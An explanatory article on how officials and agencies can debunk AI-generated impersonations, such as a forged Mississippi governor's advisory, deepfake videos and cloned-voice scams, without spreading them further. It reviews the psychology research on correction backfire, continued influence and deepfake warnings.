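# Correcting AI-Generated Impersonation of Officials and Organizations Without Spreading It

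## What is synthetic impersonation, and what should a correction achieve?

Synthetic impersonation is AI-generated media that falsely appears to come from, or to show, a real official or organization. It may be a video of a police chief, a phone call in a president's voice or a notice on a ministry's letterhead. The impersonated official or organization usually wants to tell the public that the item is fake, but doing so risks introducing it to people who had never come across it.

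A case from Mississippi in late 2026 is fairly typical. A fake advisory attributed to Governor Tate Reeves circulated on social media, falsely announcing statewide restrictions from January 1, 2027 on bonfires, trail rides, gatherings on horseback or ATVs, and large outdoor events. The forger added state seals, government agency identifiers, a fabricated signature and a QR code. These details come from Bureau of AI's *Fake AI-generated advisory impersonating Mississippi Gov. Tate Reeves spread on social media*, which is an entry in a public register of AI incidents and draws on a report by the local television station WAPT. Nobody has reported who made the document or which AI tool they used.

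The Mississippi Department of Public Safety responded with a public warning that the document was fraudulent, AI-generated, and had no legal authority. It asked people not to share the document or scan the QR code, and told them to check announcements through official state channels. WAPT reported the warning on December 2, 2026. SuperTalk Mississippi, a talk-radio network, published *Mississippi DPS warns of AI-generated fake public safety advisory* (2026) at 6:40 that morning, so the department had issued its warning by then. It is unknown how long the fake had been circulating.

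Forged letters from governors are older than generative AI, and Reeves had been through this before. In September 2020 some Facebook users celebrated an "official notice" in which he appeared to abolish the state's mask requirement from the start of October. O'Rourke's (2020) PolitiFact fact-check, *Fake mask letter from Mississippi Gov. Tate Reeves spreads on social media*, reproduced the poorly written text, which told businesses to take down mask signs "on or in they establishments." Collins's *A Scammer Forged a Letter from Alabama's Governor*, written for hunters, describes a similar case. That letter, also ungrammatical, announced a ban on cellular trail cameras, listed the penalties for a first, second and third violation, and carried a fake signature from Governor Kay Ivey. Clumsy prose used to be an easy clue for readers. AI tools remove it, along with much of the labor of producing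 a plausible seal or layout.

### The forms it takes

A deepfake is a video, image or voice recording made or altered by AI so that a person seems to say or do something they did not. Most people probably associate the word with video and audio posted in public. In July 2026 the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3), which takes reports of online fraud, renewed a warning about people posing as its staff. According to SC Media's *FBI warns of scammers impersonating agency online* (2026), fraudsters were using AI-generated videos of senior FBI officials to send viewers to imitation IC3 websites. Victims of cybercrime filed reports on the fake sites, and the scammers collected the information they entered for further fraud. Because fakes like these are public, the FBI and journalists can find them.

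Cloned-voice calls and messages are harder to track, because each one reaches a single phone. In January 2024, voters in New Hampshire received automated calls that imitated President Biden's voice and urged them not to vote in the state's primary. It is hard to say how common such calls are. The FBI's *Scammers Impersonating Law Enforcement and Government Officials in Fraud Schemes* (2026) reports nearly 61,000 complaints about these impersonation scams between January 2025 and July 2026, with losses of more than $1.6 billion, or roughly $26,000 per complaint. Most of the scammers made contact through unsolicited phone calls. But the total includes scams with and without AI, and it leaves out victims who never complained. Scammers also urge their targets not to tell family, friends, banks or the police about the call, which cuts them off from the people most likely to correct them.

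Fewer than 10% of people can recognize an audio deepfake, according to an estimate in CBS News' *AI deepfakes pose risks to consumers, voters and others, security experts warn*. The estimate comes from Doppel, a security company with an interest in the result, so it deserves some caution.

Forged documents, like the Mississippi advisory, are cheap to make and easy to share as images. They can also send people to suspicious websites. Desoto County News' *Panola County sheriff's office warns of fake toll notice* covers another Mississippi forgery, which nobody has attributed to AI. Recipients supposedly owed unpaid tolls, though the state has no toll roads. When the sheriff's staff followed the QR code, it took them first to a site with a clothing shop's name and then to a second, unrelated address. The Department of Public Safety's advice about the QR code in the fake advisory therefore mattered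 as much as its denial of the restrictions.

A fake news bulletin impersonates both the broadcaster whose logo or presenter appears on screen and the official whose supposed announcement the presenter reads out. Either could issue the correction, but neither controls what reaches the other's audience.

Advertisements differ from the other cases because the maker may be open about who is behind them. In October 2026 Scott Colom, the Democratic candidate for a US Senate seat in Mississippi, ran AI-generated ads against the Republican senator, Cindy Hyde-Smith. *Scott Colom's AI Video of Cindy Hyde-Smith Raises Concerns About Deception* (Harrison, 2026) described one that showed a fictional depiction of the senator. On October 23 the state's attorney general, Lynn Fitch, told the campaign that its ads appeared to violate Mississippi's deepfake law and that her office might ask a court for an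 injunction. *AG warns Colom to pull A.I. ads or face injunction* (Arrington, 2026) reported that Colom agreed to delete them, saying he did not want Fitch to spend taxpayers' money on a lawsuit. *Scott Colom's campaign pulls ads after warning from Attorney General* (Ducre, 2026) reported that there were two ads, posted on the campaign's Facebook and Instagram accounts. Arrington also noted a similar dispute in Georgia over Republican AI-generated ads aimed at the Democratic senator Jon Ossoff.

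### Two ways to do harm

The obvious harm occurs when people believe a fake and act on it. A shopkeeper takes down the mask signs, a hunter leaves the trail cameras at home, or a fraud victim types a bank account number into the wrong website. Telling these people "this is not from us" is useful if it reaches them in time.

But people can also be influenced by an item they know is fake. A voter may watch an AI-generated senator say something callous, know that the senator never said it, and still think a little less of her. Political cartoons have always worked this way. Experiments with deepfakes suggest that some of the influence remains even after a warning. If so, a correction that establishes only that the item is fake gives this voter no new information. Fitch's demand in the Colom case was different, because deleting an ad keeps it from people who have not yet seen it, whether or not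 they would have known it was fake.

Impersonation also makes people doubt genuine messages. *Scammers are making the government harder to trust* (Melear, 2026) argues that as impersonation scams multiply, agencies struggle to convince Americans that legitimate calls and texts come from the government. An expert on the security of political campaigns told CBS News, "When you can't tell what's legitimate, you question everything." If a health department persuades everyone to ignore texts in its name, it stops the scammers' texts from working but loses a way to reach people in an emergency. So a correction needs to do more than make people suspicious. Ideally, it also leaves them knowing where to find the real announcements.

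### Belief and exposure

Here, belief means thinking that the fake is genuine or that its claim is true. Exposure means having encountered the fake or its claim in any form, including inside a correction. Newcomers are people who had not encountered the fake before the correction reached them. A response can reduce belief while increasing exposure, even though most people who believe a fake have seen it.

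In an invented county of 10,000 adults, a fake document announcing a bonfire ban has reached 1,000 people, and 400 of them believe it. The sheriff posts a picture of the document with FAKE stamped across it. The post reaches 600 of the people who had already seen the document, including 240 who believe it, and 180 of those 240 change their minds. The number of believers falls from 400 to 220. But the post also reaches 4,000 people who had not seen the document, so the number exposed to it rises from 1,000 to 5,000.

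Most newcomers will understand the stamp. A few will scroll past too quickly, or remember the ban a month later and forget the rest. If 2% of them end up believing in it, that is 80 people, the county has 300 believers, and the post has done some good. If 5% do, that is 200 people and the total is 420, slightly worse than before the sheriff said anything. The break-even point is 4.5%. More generally, suppose a correction reaches S people who have already seen the fake and lowers the share of them who believe it by d. It also reaches N newcomers, a share q of whom come away believing the fake. Then the number of believers changes by

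Nq − Sd.

In the county, S is 600, d is 0.3 and N is 4,000. An agency with a huge following that corrects an obscure fake has a large N and a small S, so it can tolerate only a tiny q.

The formula leaves out one effect that favors the sheriff's post and one that counts against it. Some of the newcomers would have seen the fake the following week anyway, so the post warns them in advance. But if a fake can influence people who know it is fake, 4,000 extra exposures do some harm even when q is zero. A survey limited to people who had seen the original document would miss all of this. It would find that belief had dropped from 40% to 22%, and the sheriff would look very successful.

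Corrections vary a good deal in how much of the fake they repeat. In April 2026 Louisiana's attorney general, Liz Murrill, warned residents about a text message that falsely bore the name of the state's Department of Justice. Her office posted the warning on Facebook and other social media with screenshots of the text, and Legal Newsline then reprinted the wording. No one has said that AI produced the message, but a correction would spread an AI-generated fake in the same way. Murrill had a reason to show the text, because her office was getting "a ton of calls" from people asking whether it was legitimate. The calls suggest that S was already large, and people who have received the message need to be able to recognize it.

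Mississippi's emergency management agency took the other course with the 2020 mask letter. Its tweet, which O'Rourke quoted, said a "letter" supposedly from the governor's office was fake and sent readers to the Secretary of State's website for the real executive orders. The tweet did not mention masks, so a newcomer would have learned only that a forged letter existed, whereas anyone who opened O'Rourke's fact-check could read the full text. But a person who had only seen a friend repeat the claim might not have connected it with the tweet. The claim was also awkward to deny outright, because the real mask order was due to expire on September 30 unless Reeves extended it.

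IC3 went further in July 2026, stating that it has no social media presence. Anyone who remembers this can reject any fake IC3 profile, including future ones, without first seeing an example.

### The possible responses

A correction is any message telling people that a fake is false. A retraction does only this, as when a governor's office says it did not issue an advisory. A refutation also explains why the item is false, as the Panola County sheriff did by pointing out that Mississippi has no toll roads. A warning can be specific, telling people that a particular item is fake, or generic, telling them that fakes exist. Prebunking, also called inoculation, means warning people about a falsehood or a manipulation technique before they encounter it.

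Other responses need no public statement about the fake. Removal means the publisher or platform takes the item down. A provenance signal is information attached to a file about where it came from and what changes people have made to it. The main open standard for this is C2PA, from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, and the cryptographically signed records that follow it are called content credentials. The impersonated body can also stay silent, which adds no exposure but does not correct the people who already believe the fake.

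Psychologists have named several problems that can arise with corrections. The continued influence effect is people's reliance on false information even after a clear correction. In the county, it would keep d small. A backfire effect occurs when people believe a falsehood more after a correction than they would have without one, though researchers dispute how often this happens. The illusory truth effect is the tendency for a claim to seem truer because one has met it before. It is the main reason to worry about the sheriff's newcomers, who probably would not have thought of a bonfire ban on their own but have now read about one.

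## Can a correction make people believe a fake they had never seen?

In the invented county, whether the sheriff's post did good or harm depended on q, the share of newcomers who came away believing in the bonfire ban. Psychologists have debated a version of this question since the mid-2000s. Some once thought the risk serious enough to advise communicators against repeating a falsehood even to deny it. Later experiments mostly suggest that the risk is small, with one exception that matters to anyone who has to deny a claim about themselves.

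### The flu flyer

The worry that a correction can spread a falsehood comes largely from an unpublished 2007 study by Skurnik, Yoon and Schwarz, who gave people a flyer that set "myths" about the flu vaccine beside "facts". Half an hour later, readers misremembered a substantial share of the myths as facts, and they thought worse of the vaccine than people who had not seen the flyer. Ecker, Lewandowsky and Chadwick (2020), in *Can corrections spread misinformation to new audiences?*, call this the only clear demonstration of a familiarity backfire effect, in which a correction makes a falsehood more familiar and therefore more believable. A 2005 paper from Skurnik's group had reported that older adults were more likely to remember a myth as a fact three days later if they had read several retractions of it rather than one. But that study had no comparison group that had seen neither the claims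 nor the retractions, so it could not show that correcting a myth was worse than saying nothing.

Cook and Lewandowsky's *Debunking Handbook* (2011) advised communicators to avoid repeating a myth as far as possible. Lewandowsky seems to have changed his mind, because he also co-wrote the 2020 paper, which calls such advice unwarranted. The worry is still common outside psychology. Nibat, Trendel and colleagues surveyed 301 managers for *Familiarity backfire effects?* (2026), and 69% had heard that a correction might backfire. Their concern about it averaged 67 on a scale from 0 to 100.

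### Familiarity and recollection

The advice rests on a plausible theory that remembering a statement involves two processes, familiarity and recollection. Familiarity is the quick, automatic sense of having met something before. Recollection takes more time and effort, and it brings back details such as who made the statement and whether it was true. Familiarity holds up fairly well over time but recollection fades, so a month after the sheriff's post, a resident may find "bonfire ban" familiar but not remember the stamp across the document.

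She may then take the ban's familiarity as a sign that it is real. This is the illusory truth effect, and psychologists explain it in two ways. Familiarity may suggest that many other people believe the claim, or a familiar statement may be easier to take in, and people mistake that ease for a sign of truth.

On this account, people who had never seen the fake should be at the greatest risk, because the first encounter with a claim adds the most familiarity. People may also infer from a correction that somebody believes the claim, since otherwise nobody would bother to correct it.

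### Three experiments with newcomers

Ecker and colleagues designed their experiments to make a backfire effect as likely as possible. They asked 91 people how familiar and believable 48 claims were, then kept six true and six false ones that hardly anybody knew, such as the true claim that Scotland's national animal is the unicorn. They presented the claims as social media posts. Each fact-check, from a fictional group called Facts First, repeated the claim and labeled it TRUE with a green tick or FALSE with a red cross. The fact-checks gave no explanation, because that would have given readers more to remember later.

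The researchers compared four groups:

- people who saw only the claims, with no hint of whether they were true;
- people who saw only the fact-checks, and who were therefore newcomers like the sheriff's 4,000;
- people who saw the claims and then the fact-checks;
- people who saw nothing and took only the final test.

A week later, everyone scored 24 statements from 0 to 10. The statements agreed or conflicted with the claims without repeating them, so the scores showed how far a person was reasoning as if a claim were true. The researchers asked about the claims directly only after this, because that question would introduce the claims to the people who had seen nothing.

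In the first experiment, with 371 people, the corrections backfired slightly. People who had seen only the corrections averaged 5.40 on the false claims, against 5.06 for people who had seen nothing. The two groups scored almost the same on the direct question (4.39 against 4.38). The sample was also too small, because the team had calculated the number of people needed for two groups and then divided them among four.

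So they ran the experiment again with 939 people, and tested some of them right away as well as others after a week. These are the average scores for the false claims, where a higher score means more reasoning in line with the falsehood:

| What people saw | Test right away | Test a week later |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 5.01 (one test only) | |
| The claims only | 5.22 | 5.51 |
| The corrections only | 3.65 | 4.99 |
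| The claims, then the corrections | 3.49 | 4.98 |

The backfire had disappeared. After a week, newcomers who had read only the corrections scored 4.99, practically the same as people who had never heard of the claims. The benefit had disappeared too, as newcomers had scored well below people who had seen nothing right after they read the corrections. People who had already seen the claims still benefited, scoring 4.98 with a correction and 5.51 without one.

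Fact-checks of true claims lasted better than fact-checks of false ones. On the direct question, belief in true claims that people had seen only with a TRUE tag was 5.56 right away and 5.71 after a week, while belief in false claims seen only with a FALSE tag rose from 2.37 to 3.99. The memory account explains this difference, because familiarity and recollection both lead people to accept a true claim but work against each other when the claim is false. Familiarity therefore seems to weaken corrections, though it does not reverse them.

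A third experiment, with 408 people, tested distraction by having participants hold a pattern of dots in memory while they read each fact-check. This is probably the closest laboratory equivalent to a resident scrolling past the sheriff's post too quickly. Newcomers given a difficult pattern scored 5.08 a week later, against 5.11 for people who had seen nothing. Those given a trivially easy pattern scored 4.74, so the corrections still helped them after a week. Across the three experiments, the researchers calculated that the scores were about nine times more likely if the corrections had no effect on newcomers than if they had one.

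The sheriff can use these results to check whether q is as high as 4.5%, the county's break-even share. If 4.5% of newcomers came away certain of a claim they would otherwise have scored at 5, the group's average would rise by about 0.23. Across the three experiments, people who saw nothing averaged 5.06 and newcomers who saw only the corrections averaged 5.01. Each average had a standard error (roughly, the margin of chance) of 0.05 or 0.06, so a rise of 0.23 would probably have shown up.

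There are two reasons for caution, though. An average can hide a few people who came to believe the fake among the larger number who remember the red cross marking it as false. People who saw nothing are also an odd baseline, because they have to guess about an obscure claim and so rate it near the middle of the scale. A resident who has never heard of a bonfire ban doesn't half believe in it, so she lights her bonfire. Open-ended questions come closer to her situation because they don't mention the ban.

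### Denials that come out of nowhere

The best-known result on the other side comes from an experiment with ordinary stories instead of fact-checks. In *Correcting the unknown*, Autry and Duarte (2021) had students read a passage in which, for example, a character sees a car. Some versions said that the car was blue, some later said that it was not, and some did both. Students who read only the correction relied on the idea that the car was blue more than students who read nothing about its color.

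Autry and Duarte's explanation relies on what linguists call an unlicensed negation, a denial of something that nobody has raised and that the listener would not have expected. Such a denial is harder to understand than a denial of a known rumor, and the extra effort may fix the false idea in memory. On this view, a FALSE tag under a claim is harmless because the claim it denies is already there, which would explain why Ecker and colleagues found so little effect.

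The result is fragile. It came from a single passage, and the effect was no longer statistically significant when Autry and Duarte used six passages in a second experiment. Prike, Blackley and colleagues (2023), in *Examining the replicability of backfire effects after standalone corrections*, also point out that some of the denials were strange. One passage mentioned a big table that "turned out to be not square". People generally assume that a speaker mentions something for a reason, so a reader may conclude that somebody had grounds for thinking the table was square.

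Prike and colleagues therefore wrote news reports in which a denial would sound natural and concern the cause of an event. One described a Tokyo football club that had left out its star winger, Yasuto Tanaka. In some versions an early paragraph blamed a failed drug test, and in some the team's chairman denied this. Readers who saw only the denial might well have taken the drug test as the explanation, since people dislike leaving an event unexplained and the report offered no other cause.

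In the first experiment, 276 people answered questions in their own words, such as how the club could avoid the situation in future. Scorers counted the answers that treated the denied cause as real. Readers who had seen only the denial did not give significantly more of these answers than readers who had seen no cause at all. The second experiment used rating scales and 604 people, about half of whom returned after a week. Right away, the denial alone lowered reliance on the false cause by about half a standard deviation. After a week it made no difference, and the data were about twelve times more likely if the denial had no effect than if it had one. The fact-checks of obscure claims had followed the same pattern.

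Autry has since found backfire again. In *Unlicensed Corrections Violate the Gricean Maxims of Communication*, Thomas and Autry (2024) used text messages about the meanings of new words. People who received a denial without context to explain it later used the wrong meaning more than people who received no information. (The maxims are Paul Grice's rules of cooperative conversation, one of which is to be relevant.) The two camps now disagree little on matters that affect an agency. Both think a denial is riskier when the reader cannot see why anyone is making it.

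If an agency posts "Bonfires are not banned" without explanation, people might wonder why. "Someone is circulating a forged notice with our seal on it" gives the reason immediately. Mississippi's emergency agency took this approach in 2020 without mentioning masks. None of these experiments tested an agency's notices, but this wording takes no extra effort.

### When readers distrust the denial

Two of the reports in Prike and colleagues' first experiment, Tanaka's and one about a local government's budget deficit, produced slightly different results from the others. Readers who saw only the denial mentioned the denied cause slightly more often, and in both reports the person denying it had something to protect.

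The third experiment, again with 276 people, followed this up. Beforehand, 50 readers had rated how skeptical the denials made them, from 0 to 10. The average was 6.22 for a city spokesperson's denial that building a stadium had caused the budget overrun and an agent's denial that an athlete had failed a drug test. Denials about a house fire and a car crash averaged 3.2. In the main experiment, participants either read a denial or did not, and nobody saw the false cause stated as true.

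The two distrusted denials backfired in the answers people wrote in their own words. People who read them relied on the denied cause more than people who had seen no denial. One participant, writing about the deficit and the official statement, reasoned that "it is probably due to the sports arena". On rating scales given to the same people, the trusted denials helped, but the distrusted ones appeared to have no effect. The data were almost nine times more likely if the distrusted denials had no effect than if they had one.

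Neither measure is clearly more trustworthy. Prike and colleagues note that scores on written answers start close to zero, so mentioning a cause can only raise them, which makes a false alarm more likely. But people who have never seen a fake also start with no belief in it, so an official's denial can only raise that too. Rating scales mention the stadium to everyone, including people who would never have thought of it, so they may hide the effect being tested. The scorers also gave no points to written answers that mentioned a cause only to reject it. The written answers therefore deserve some weight, although they come from one experiment with two distrusted scenarios.

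An impersonated official is always denying something about themselves, so they are more like the city spokesperson than Facts First. How much more depends on the fake. The Mississippi Department of Public Safety is the natural authority on whether it issued an advisory about trail rides, and it would gain little by lying. A minister whose cloned voice appears to accept a bribe would deny it whether or not the recording was real. A newcomer who already distrusts the minister may first hear about the bribe from the denial, and then reason as the stadium reader did. Prike and colleagues suggest that doubting a self-serving denial may be rational. The two sources in their study had a motive to lie but no record of lying, and the researchers think a notoriously untrustworthy source might produce a stronger effect. This is one reason the choice of messenger matters.

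Ecker and colleagues also suggest, but did not test, that a government spokesperson who announces "no plans for a carbon tax" may convince everyone that no such tax is coming and still leave some of them thinking of climate policy as a threat to their finances.

### Vaccine myths and political beliefs

Apart from the flyer, the strongest evidence for familiarity backfire came from vaccines. In 2017 Pluviano and colleagues gave some of their 120 participants a list of vaccine myths with a fact under each. A week later, compared with a control group, these people were more worried about side effects, believed more strongly in the discredited link between vaccines and autism, and were less willing to vaccinate. In 2019 a second study, with 60 parents, reported the same pattern for side effects and autism.

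Ecker, Sharkey and Swire-Thompson (2023), in *Correcting vaccine misinformation*, repeated the 2017 study with 380 people in Britain and the original materials. They asked seven questions on each topic, where Pluviano's team had asked one. They also added a version that listed the myths and labeled them as myths but gave no facts. If familiarity with a myth makes people believe it, this should be the worst possible correction. No version left people with more false beliefs than the control group, either immediately or a week later. The version that paired myths with facts reduced worry about side effects and belief in the autism link, at least right away. The list of myths without facts had little effect.

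The replication also shows how easily researchers can mistake noise for backfire. Right after reading, 20% of the control group, which had read only general advice about safer healthcare, had moved toward the false beliefs, compared with 5% of people who read the myths with facts. By the following week the figures were 10% and 12%, respectively. Some people give slightly different answers when asked the same question twice. *Does fact-checking COVID-19 fake news on social media correct readers' false beliefs?*, a study of young people in China, counts 14.1% of readers as negatively affected by the fact-check of one story, while 41.4% moved away from the falsehood. We cannot attribute the 14.1% to the fact-check without knowing how many readers would have moved toward the falsehood anyway.

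Even the original flu flyer did not backfire when Cameron and colleagues included it in a 2013 trial that tested people's knowledge after a week. Presenting myths with facts gave the best results, and a version that avoided repeating the myths gave the worst. Older adults, whose recollection is weaker, have not shown backfire either. Shaping Tomorrow's World's *Qualifying the Familiarity Backfire Effect* describes a test with 124 people over 50, some of whom were tested after three weeks. Corrections worked less well after a long delay, but belief stayed below its starting level. *Different vaccination debunking interventions* (2025), by Morgan, Kornides and colleagues, compared three ways of correcting vaccine myths among 890 US adults who had concerns about vaccine safety. According to Penn Medicine, none of the three lowered people's intention to get a booster, and stating the myth and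 then the fact raised it.

Most people have already heard these vaccine myths, so the trials are better evidence about familiarity in general than about people who had never seen the claim. They do suggest that repeating a fake in a correction can help people who already know it. In the eye-movement study *Real-time processing of misinformation and its correction*, a retraction similarly worked better when it explicitly reminded readers of the original falsehood, probably because they could then see what it replaced. In the county example, naming the bonfire ban should raise d, the fall in belief among people who have seen the document.

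The worldview backfire effect is a separate idea, in which people defend a belief that matters to them and end up holding it more firmly. In an interview with Columbia Journalism Review, a researcher traced the concern to a 2010 article in which very conservative Americans believed more strongly in Iraq's weapons of mass destruction after learning that nobody had found any. Ethan Porter and Thomas Wood then tested 52 issues with a similar design and found no backfire on any of them. *Disputed tags on election misinformation can backfire among Trump supporters* (Dolan, 2024) describes one exception, a study of the labels that Twitter put on false claims about the 2020 election. Backfire is clearly not the normal result, but an official whose opponents want the fake to be true should probably not assume that it is impossible.

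### Newer tests

Recent work by Nibat and colleagues comes closest to testing what happens when a newcomer reads a correction and then sees the fake itself. Their five studies, with 4,337 people, used false stories about companies, such as one about brewery workers urinating in Corona beer. In the fourth study, 1,400 people saw a set of stories for the first time. Each group saw the false stories labeled as false, labeled as disputed, or without a label. Later in the session, participants saw the same stories without labels, mixed with new ones, and rated the accuracy of each from 1 to 4.

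Among people who had seen no labels, false stories scored 2.10 when new and 2.31 when seen before, which is the illusory truth effect again. Stories first seen with a "false" label scored 1.77 when they reappeared. The correction had served as an advance warning, making people harder to fool than those who had never heard of the story. The vaguer "disputed" label only canceled the effect of repetition, leaving a score of 2.05. In a follow-up with 994 people and a three-day gap, both labels more than canceled it.

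This is more encouraging than the null result for obscure claims after a week. The gap was shorter, and seeing the whole story again may have reminded participants of the label. The statements in the earlier experiments gave no such reminder because they avoided repeating the claims. *Time is the fire in which message effects burn* (2026), which covers two experiments with 6,983 people, found that the effects of fact-checks largely fade within two weeks and that simple reminders make them last longer. An agency could follow up its notice a week or so later, but this would also reach more people who had never seen the fake.

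Forged public notices often use fear, so one small contrary result is relevant here. According to Genetic Literacy Project's *Using scare tactics to challenge bogus cures makes people trust false remedies* (2026), researchers at Tianjin Normal University found that a correction strengthened belief in a false cure when it named both the cure and a frightening disease. Their two experiments had 180 participants in total. Pluviano's team had also reported that frightening pictures backfired, but that effect did not appear in the larger replication, so the Tianjin finding needs testing with more people before anyone rewrites an emergency notice because of it.

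Nibat and colleagues also measured how people felt about the target of the story, which most of this research ignores. In their second study, people who had read no news rated well-known brands 5.45 out of 7 on average. People who had just seen a false story about such a brand for the first time, already labeled "false", rated the brand 3.76. For invented brands, the figures were 4.63 and 3.43. The comparison exaggerates the damage, because the people who read the stories had also been reading true, unflattering stories about other companies, and they rated each brand immediately after its story. Even so, judging a correction by belief alone can miss some of the harm, since a newcomer can accept that a story is false and still like its target less than before.

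### Short texts and videos

Nearly all of this evidence comes from participants who were paying attention to claims that fit in a sentence or two. In Ecker and colleagues' experiments, each fact-check stayed on the screen for at least three seconds, which is longer than people look at many posts. A forged advisory about bonfires is fairly similar to the material in these experiments, so an agency can name the forgery's main claim in a few words, call it false, and expect few people who hadn't seen the forgery to believe it.

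None of these researchers showed newcomers a deepfake video. A deepfake's message may fit in a sentence, but the viewer also gets a face, a voice and a manner of speaking. A FALSE tag on the written claim "the police chief took money" repeats only the claim, while a sheriff who reposts a deepfake of it with a stamp across the clip shows newcomers what looks like the chief taking the money.

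## How much of a deepfake's influence survives a warning or a fact-check?

A resident who watches the sheriff's stamped clip learns that it is fake, but she still sees the chief appear to take the money. Experiments with deepfake confessions suggest that many people like her will still believe he took it. Around half of the viewers who had read a warning beforehand judged the person in the video guilty because of what they saw, as did about the same share of those who accepted that the video was fake. Fact-checks read after watching removed most or all of the damage to a politician's reputation in one large experiment and none of it in another.

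### The gap that a retraction leaves

Psychologists knew about the continued influence effect long before deepfakes existed. *Examining the role of information integration in the continued influence effect* describes an experiment by Johnson and Seifert in which participants read a news report about a warehouse fire. The report blamed carelessly stored volatile materials and later withdrew that explanation. Participants acknowledged the retraction but still relied on the careless storage when they answered questions about the fire.

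In the mental-model account, a reader of the fire report builds a model of what happened, in which careless storage led to the fire and the fire led to the damage. The retraction removes the cause without replacing it, and people find gaps like this uncomfortable. Careless storage is the only cause she has heard of, and it fits, so she uses it again when somebody asks how the owners could prevent another fire. According to *Processing of misinformation as motivational and cognitive biases*, this is a particular problem when the correction offers no other cause. If the report had gone on to blame an arsonist, she could have explained the fire without the careless storage.

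Other explanations rely on memory. A reader may store both the claim and the correction but retrieve only the claim, or confuse their sources. This resembles the theory of familiarity and recollection, which predicted trouble for newcomers. The memory and mental-model explanations can both be partly right, but they make different predictions for the first few minutes after a correction. If the problem is memory, the claim should have less influence then, because the correction is still easy to remember. If the problem is a gap that the correction leaves in the story, the claim should keep its influence from the start. *The continued influence effect and situation models* adds evidence for a version of the mental-model account in which people fail to update their model when the retraction arrives.

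If the mental-model account is right, some fakes should be much harder to correct than others. A fake bonfire ban should be easy, because once residents learn there is no ban, nothing is left to explain. But suppose money has gone missing from a town's accounts, and a deepfake shows the police chief admitting he took it. After the town exposes the video as a fake, residents still have no other explanation for the missing money, and the chief is the only suspect most of them have heard of.

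*Did he or didn't he?* notes that some experiments find a retracted accusation still affects people's impression of the accused, while others do not. The paper suggests that the accusation may survive when it fits with everything else people have learned, as the cause of an event does, and that people can drop it more easily when it appears in a list of unrelated facts about someone's behavior.

### Confessions that never happened

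Measuring how much a deepfake still influences people who have been told it is fake requires comparing them with people who never heard its message. Earlier studies mostly compared warned and unwarned viewers, which shows whether the warning helped but not how much influence remained. *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings* (Clark and Lewandowsky, 2026) added the missing comparison and used videos made for the study, so nobody could have seen them before.

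Two of their three experiments concerned John Carter, an invented local government official. Participants read a brief introduction to him and watched a 60-second video, apparently from a hidden camera in a bar, in which he admitted taking a bribe and said where the money was. The researchers filmed an actor performing the script, then made the deepfake by swapping in another actor's face. The control group watched the genuine recording with slot machine noise covering the incriminating words, so they learned nothing about a bribe.

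Before the video, some participants read a specific warning that it had been flagged as a deepfake. Others read a generic warning that only asked them to be aware that deepfakes exist. Both warnings briefly explained the term "deepfake". After the video, everyone rated Carter's guilt from −3 ("definitely not") to +3 ("definitely yes"), with 0 labeled "impossible to say", and explained the rating in their own words.

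The first experiment split 175 American participants into two groups. Of the 75 people who read the specific warning and watched the deepfake, 53.3% judged Carter guilty and gave the video as a reason, compared with 12.0% of the 100 controls. Only ten of the 75 gave the warning as their sole reason for answering "not guilty" or "impossible to say". The warned viewers also thought Carter was less suitable for public office than the controls did.

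The second experiment, with 275 Americans, added the generic warning, viewers who read no warning, and the genuine recording. The third had 223 British participants and a very different story, in which Amelia Palmer, an invented vegan influencer, confessed to her followers that somebody had seen her eating meat. This time the researchers generated the deepfake from scratch, with a tool that they had trained on a single three-minute video of the actor. They did not make a muffled version. These are the percentages of people who judged the person guilty on the basis of the video:

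| Video | No warning | Generic warning | Specific warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carter, deepfake | 86.5% | 62.5% | 47.1% |
| Carter, genuine recording | 89.7% | 82.1% | 65.8% |
| Carter, muffled control | 10.4% | | |
| Palmer, deepfake | 87.5% | | 56.0% |
| Palmer, genuine recording | 83.3% | | 78.9% |

Without a warning, the Carter deepfake raised the share of participants who judged him guilty by 76 percentage points over the control group. With the specific warning, the increase was 37 points, so about half of the video's influence survived. Measured by average guilt ratings, a little under 40% survived. In the specific-warning group, 47.1% judged Carter guilty, but the group had only 34 people, so the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 30% to 65%. Similar results for Carter in the first experiment and for Palmer in the third make a figure near half more believable.

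Disbelief in the warning doesn't fully explain the video's influence on these viewers. Clark and Lewandowsky looked separately at people who had read a warning, watched the deepfake and then said that it was a deepfake. In the first experiment, 53.8% of these 52 people still judged Carter guilty because of the video. The figure was 44.7% of 47 people in the second experiment, some of whom had read only the generic warning, and half of 30 people in the third. All of them judged guilt within minutes of reading the warning and later said that the video was fake, so forgetting can't easily explain the result.

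The mental-model account doesn't explain it neatly either. The introduction to Carter didn't mention missing money or a suspicious contract, so there was no event for the bribe to explain. Perhaps the warning left viewers with a vague suspicion because they had nothing to go on except his apparent confession. The warning also didn't show that he was innocent, which is why the researchers labeled the middle of the scale "impossible to say" instead of treating "not guilty" as the right answer.

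### Why the warning helped less with a genuine recording

Some participants read a false warning that a genuine recording was a deepfake, which the researchers corrected at the end. The warning lowered the share who judged Carter guilty from 89.7% to 65.8%, a smaller drop than the warning about the actual deepfake caused. It made hardly any difference for Palmer, and the fall in the average guilt rating was not statistically significant.

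Viewers probably check a warning against what they see. Among people who read the specific warning before a deepfake and agreed that the video was fake, most pointed to something in the video itself, such as a visual defect (61.5% in the first experiment, 71% in the second and 80% in the third). Fewer than half mentioned the warning in any of the experiments. Clark and Lewandowsky take this as a sign that people had little trust in the warning, which appeared to come from the social media platform.

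If this is right, warnings should work less well as deepfakes improve. A deepfake without visible defects would look just like a genuine recording, so the figures for the genuine recordings, 65.8% and 78.9%, may be the best guess for how people would respond to a warning about it. This is speculative, because the statistical test in the second experiment did not show that the warning's effect differed between the two kinds of video. The data are also from 2022 to 2024, and video tools have improved a lot since then.

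### Was the confession just part of the story?

Clark and Lewandowsky themselves raise the most serious objection to these experiments, which they call nested fiction. Carter does not exist, so the deepfake is a fake recording of a man the researchers made up. Participants might reasonably have treated the whole thing as a story in which Carter takes a bribe, and answered as a filmgoer would if asked whether the villain did it. In that case, the 47.1% would be weak evidence of how people treat a fake video of their own mayor.

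The written explanations weigh somewhat against this reading. Participants discussed the video as evidence, and none seemed confused about what was fictional. But someone who took the video as part of the story would probably also write "he admitted it", and Clark and Lewandowsky say they cannot rule out this reading.

The researchers may also have exaggerated the deepfake's influence by excluding people who could not say where Carter had hidden the money, a question meant to check that participants had paid attention. Viewers who stopped listening because of the warning would probably have failed that question, and would also have been unlikely to judge Carter guilty.

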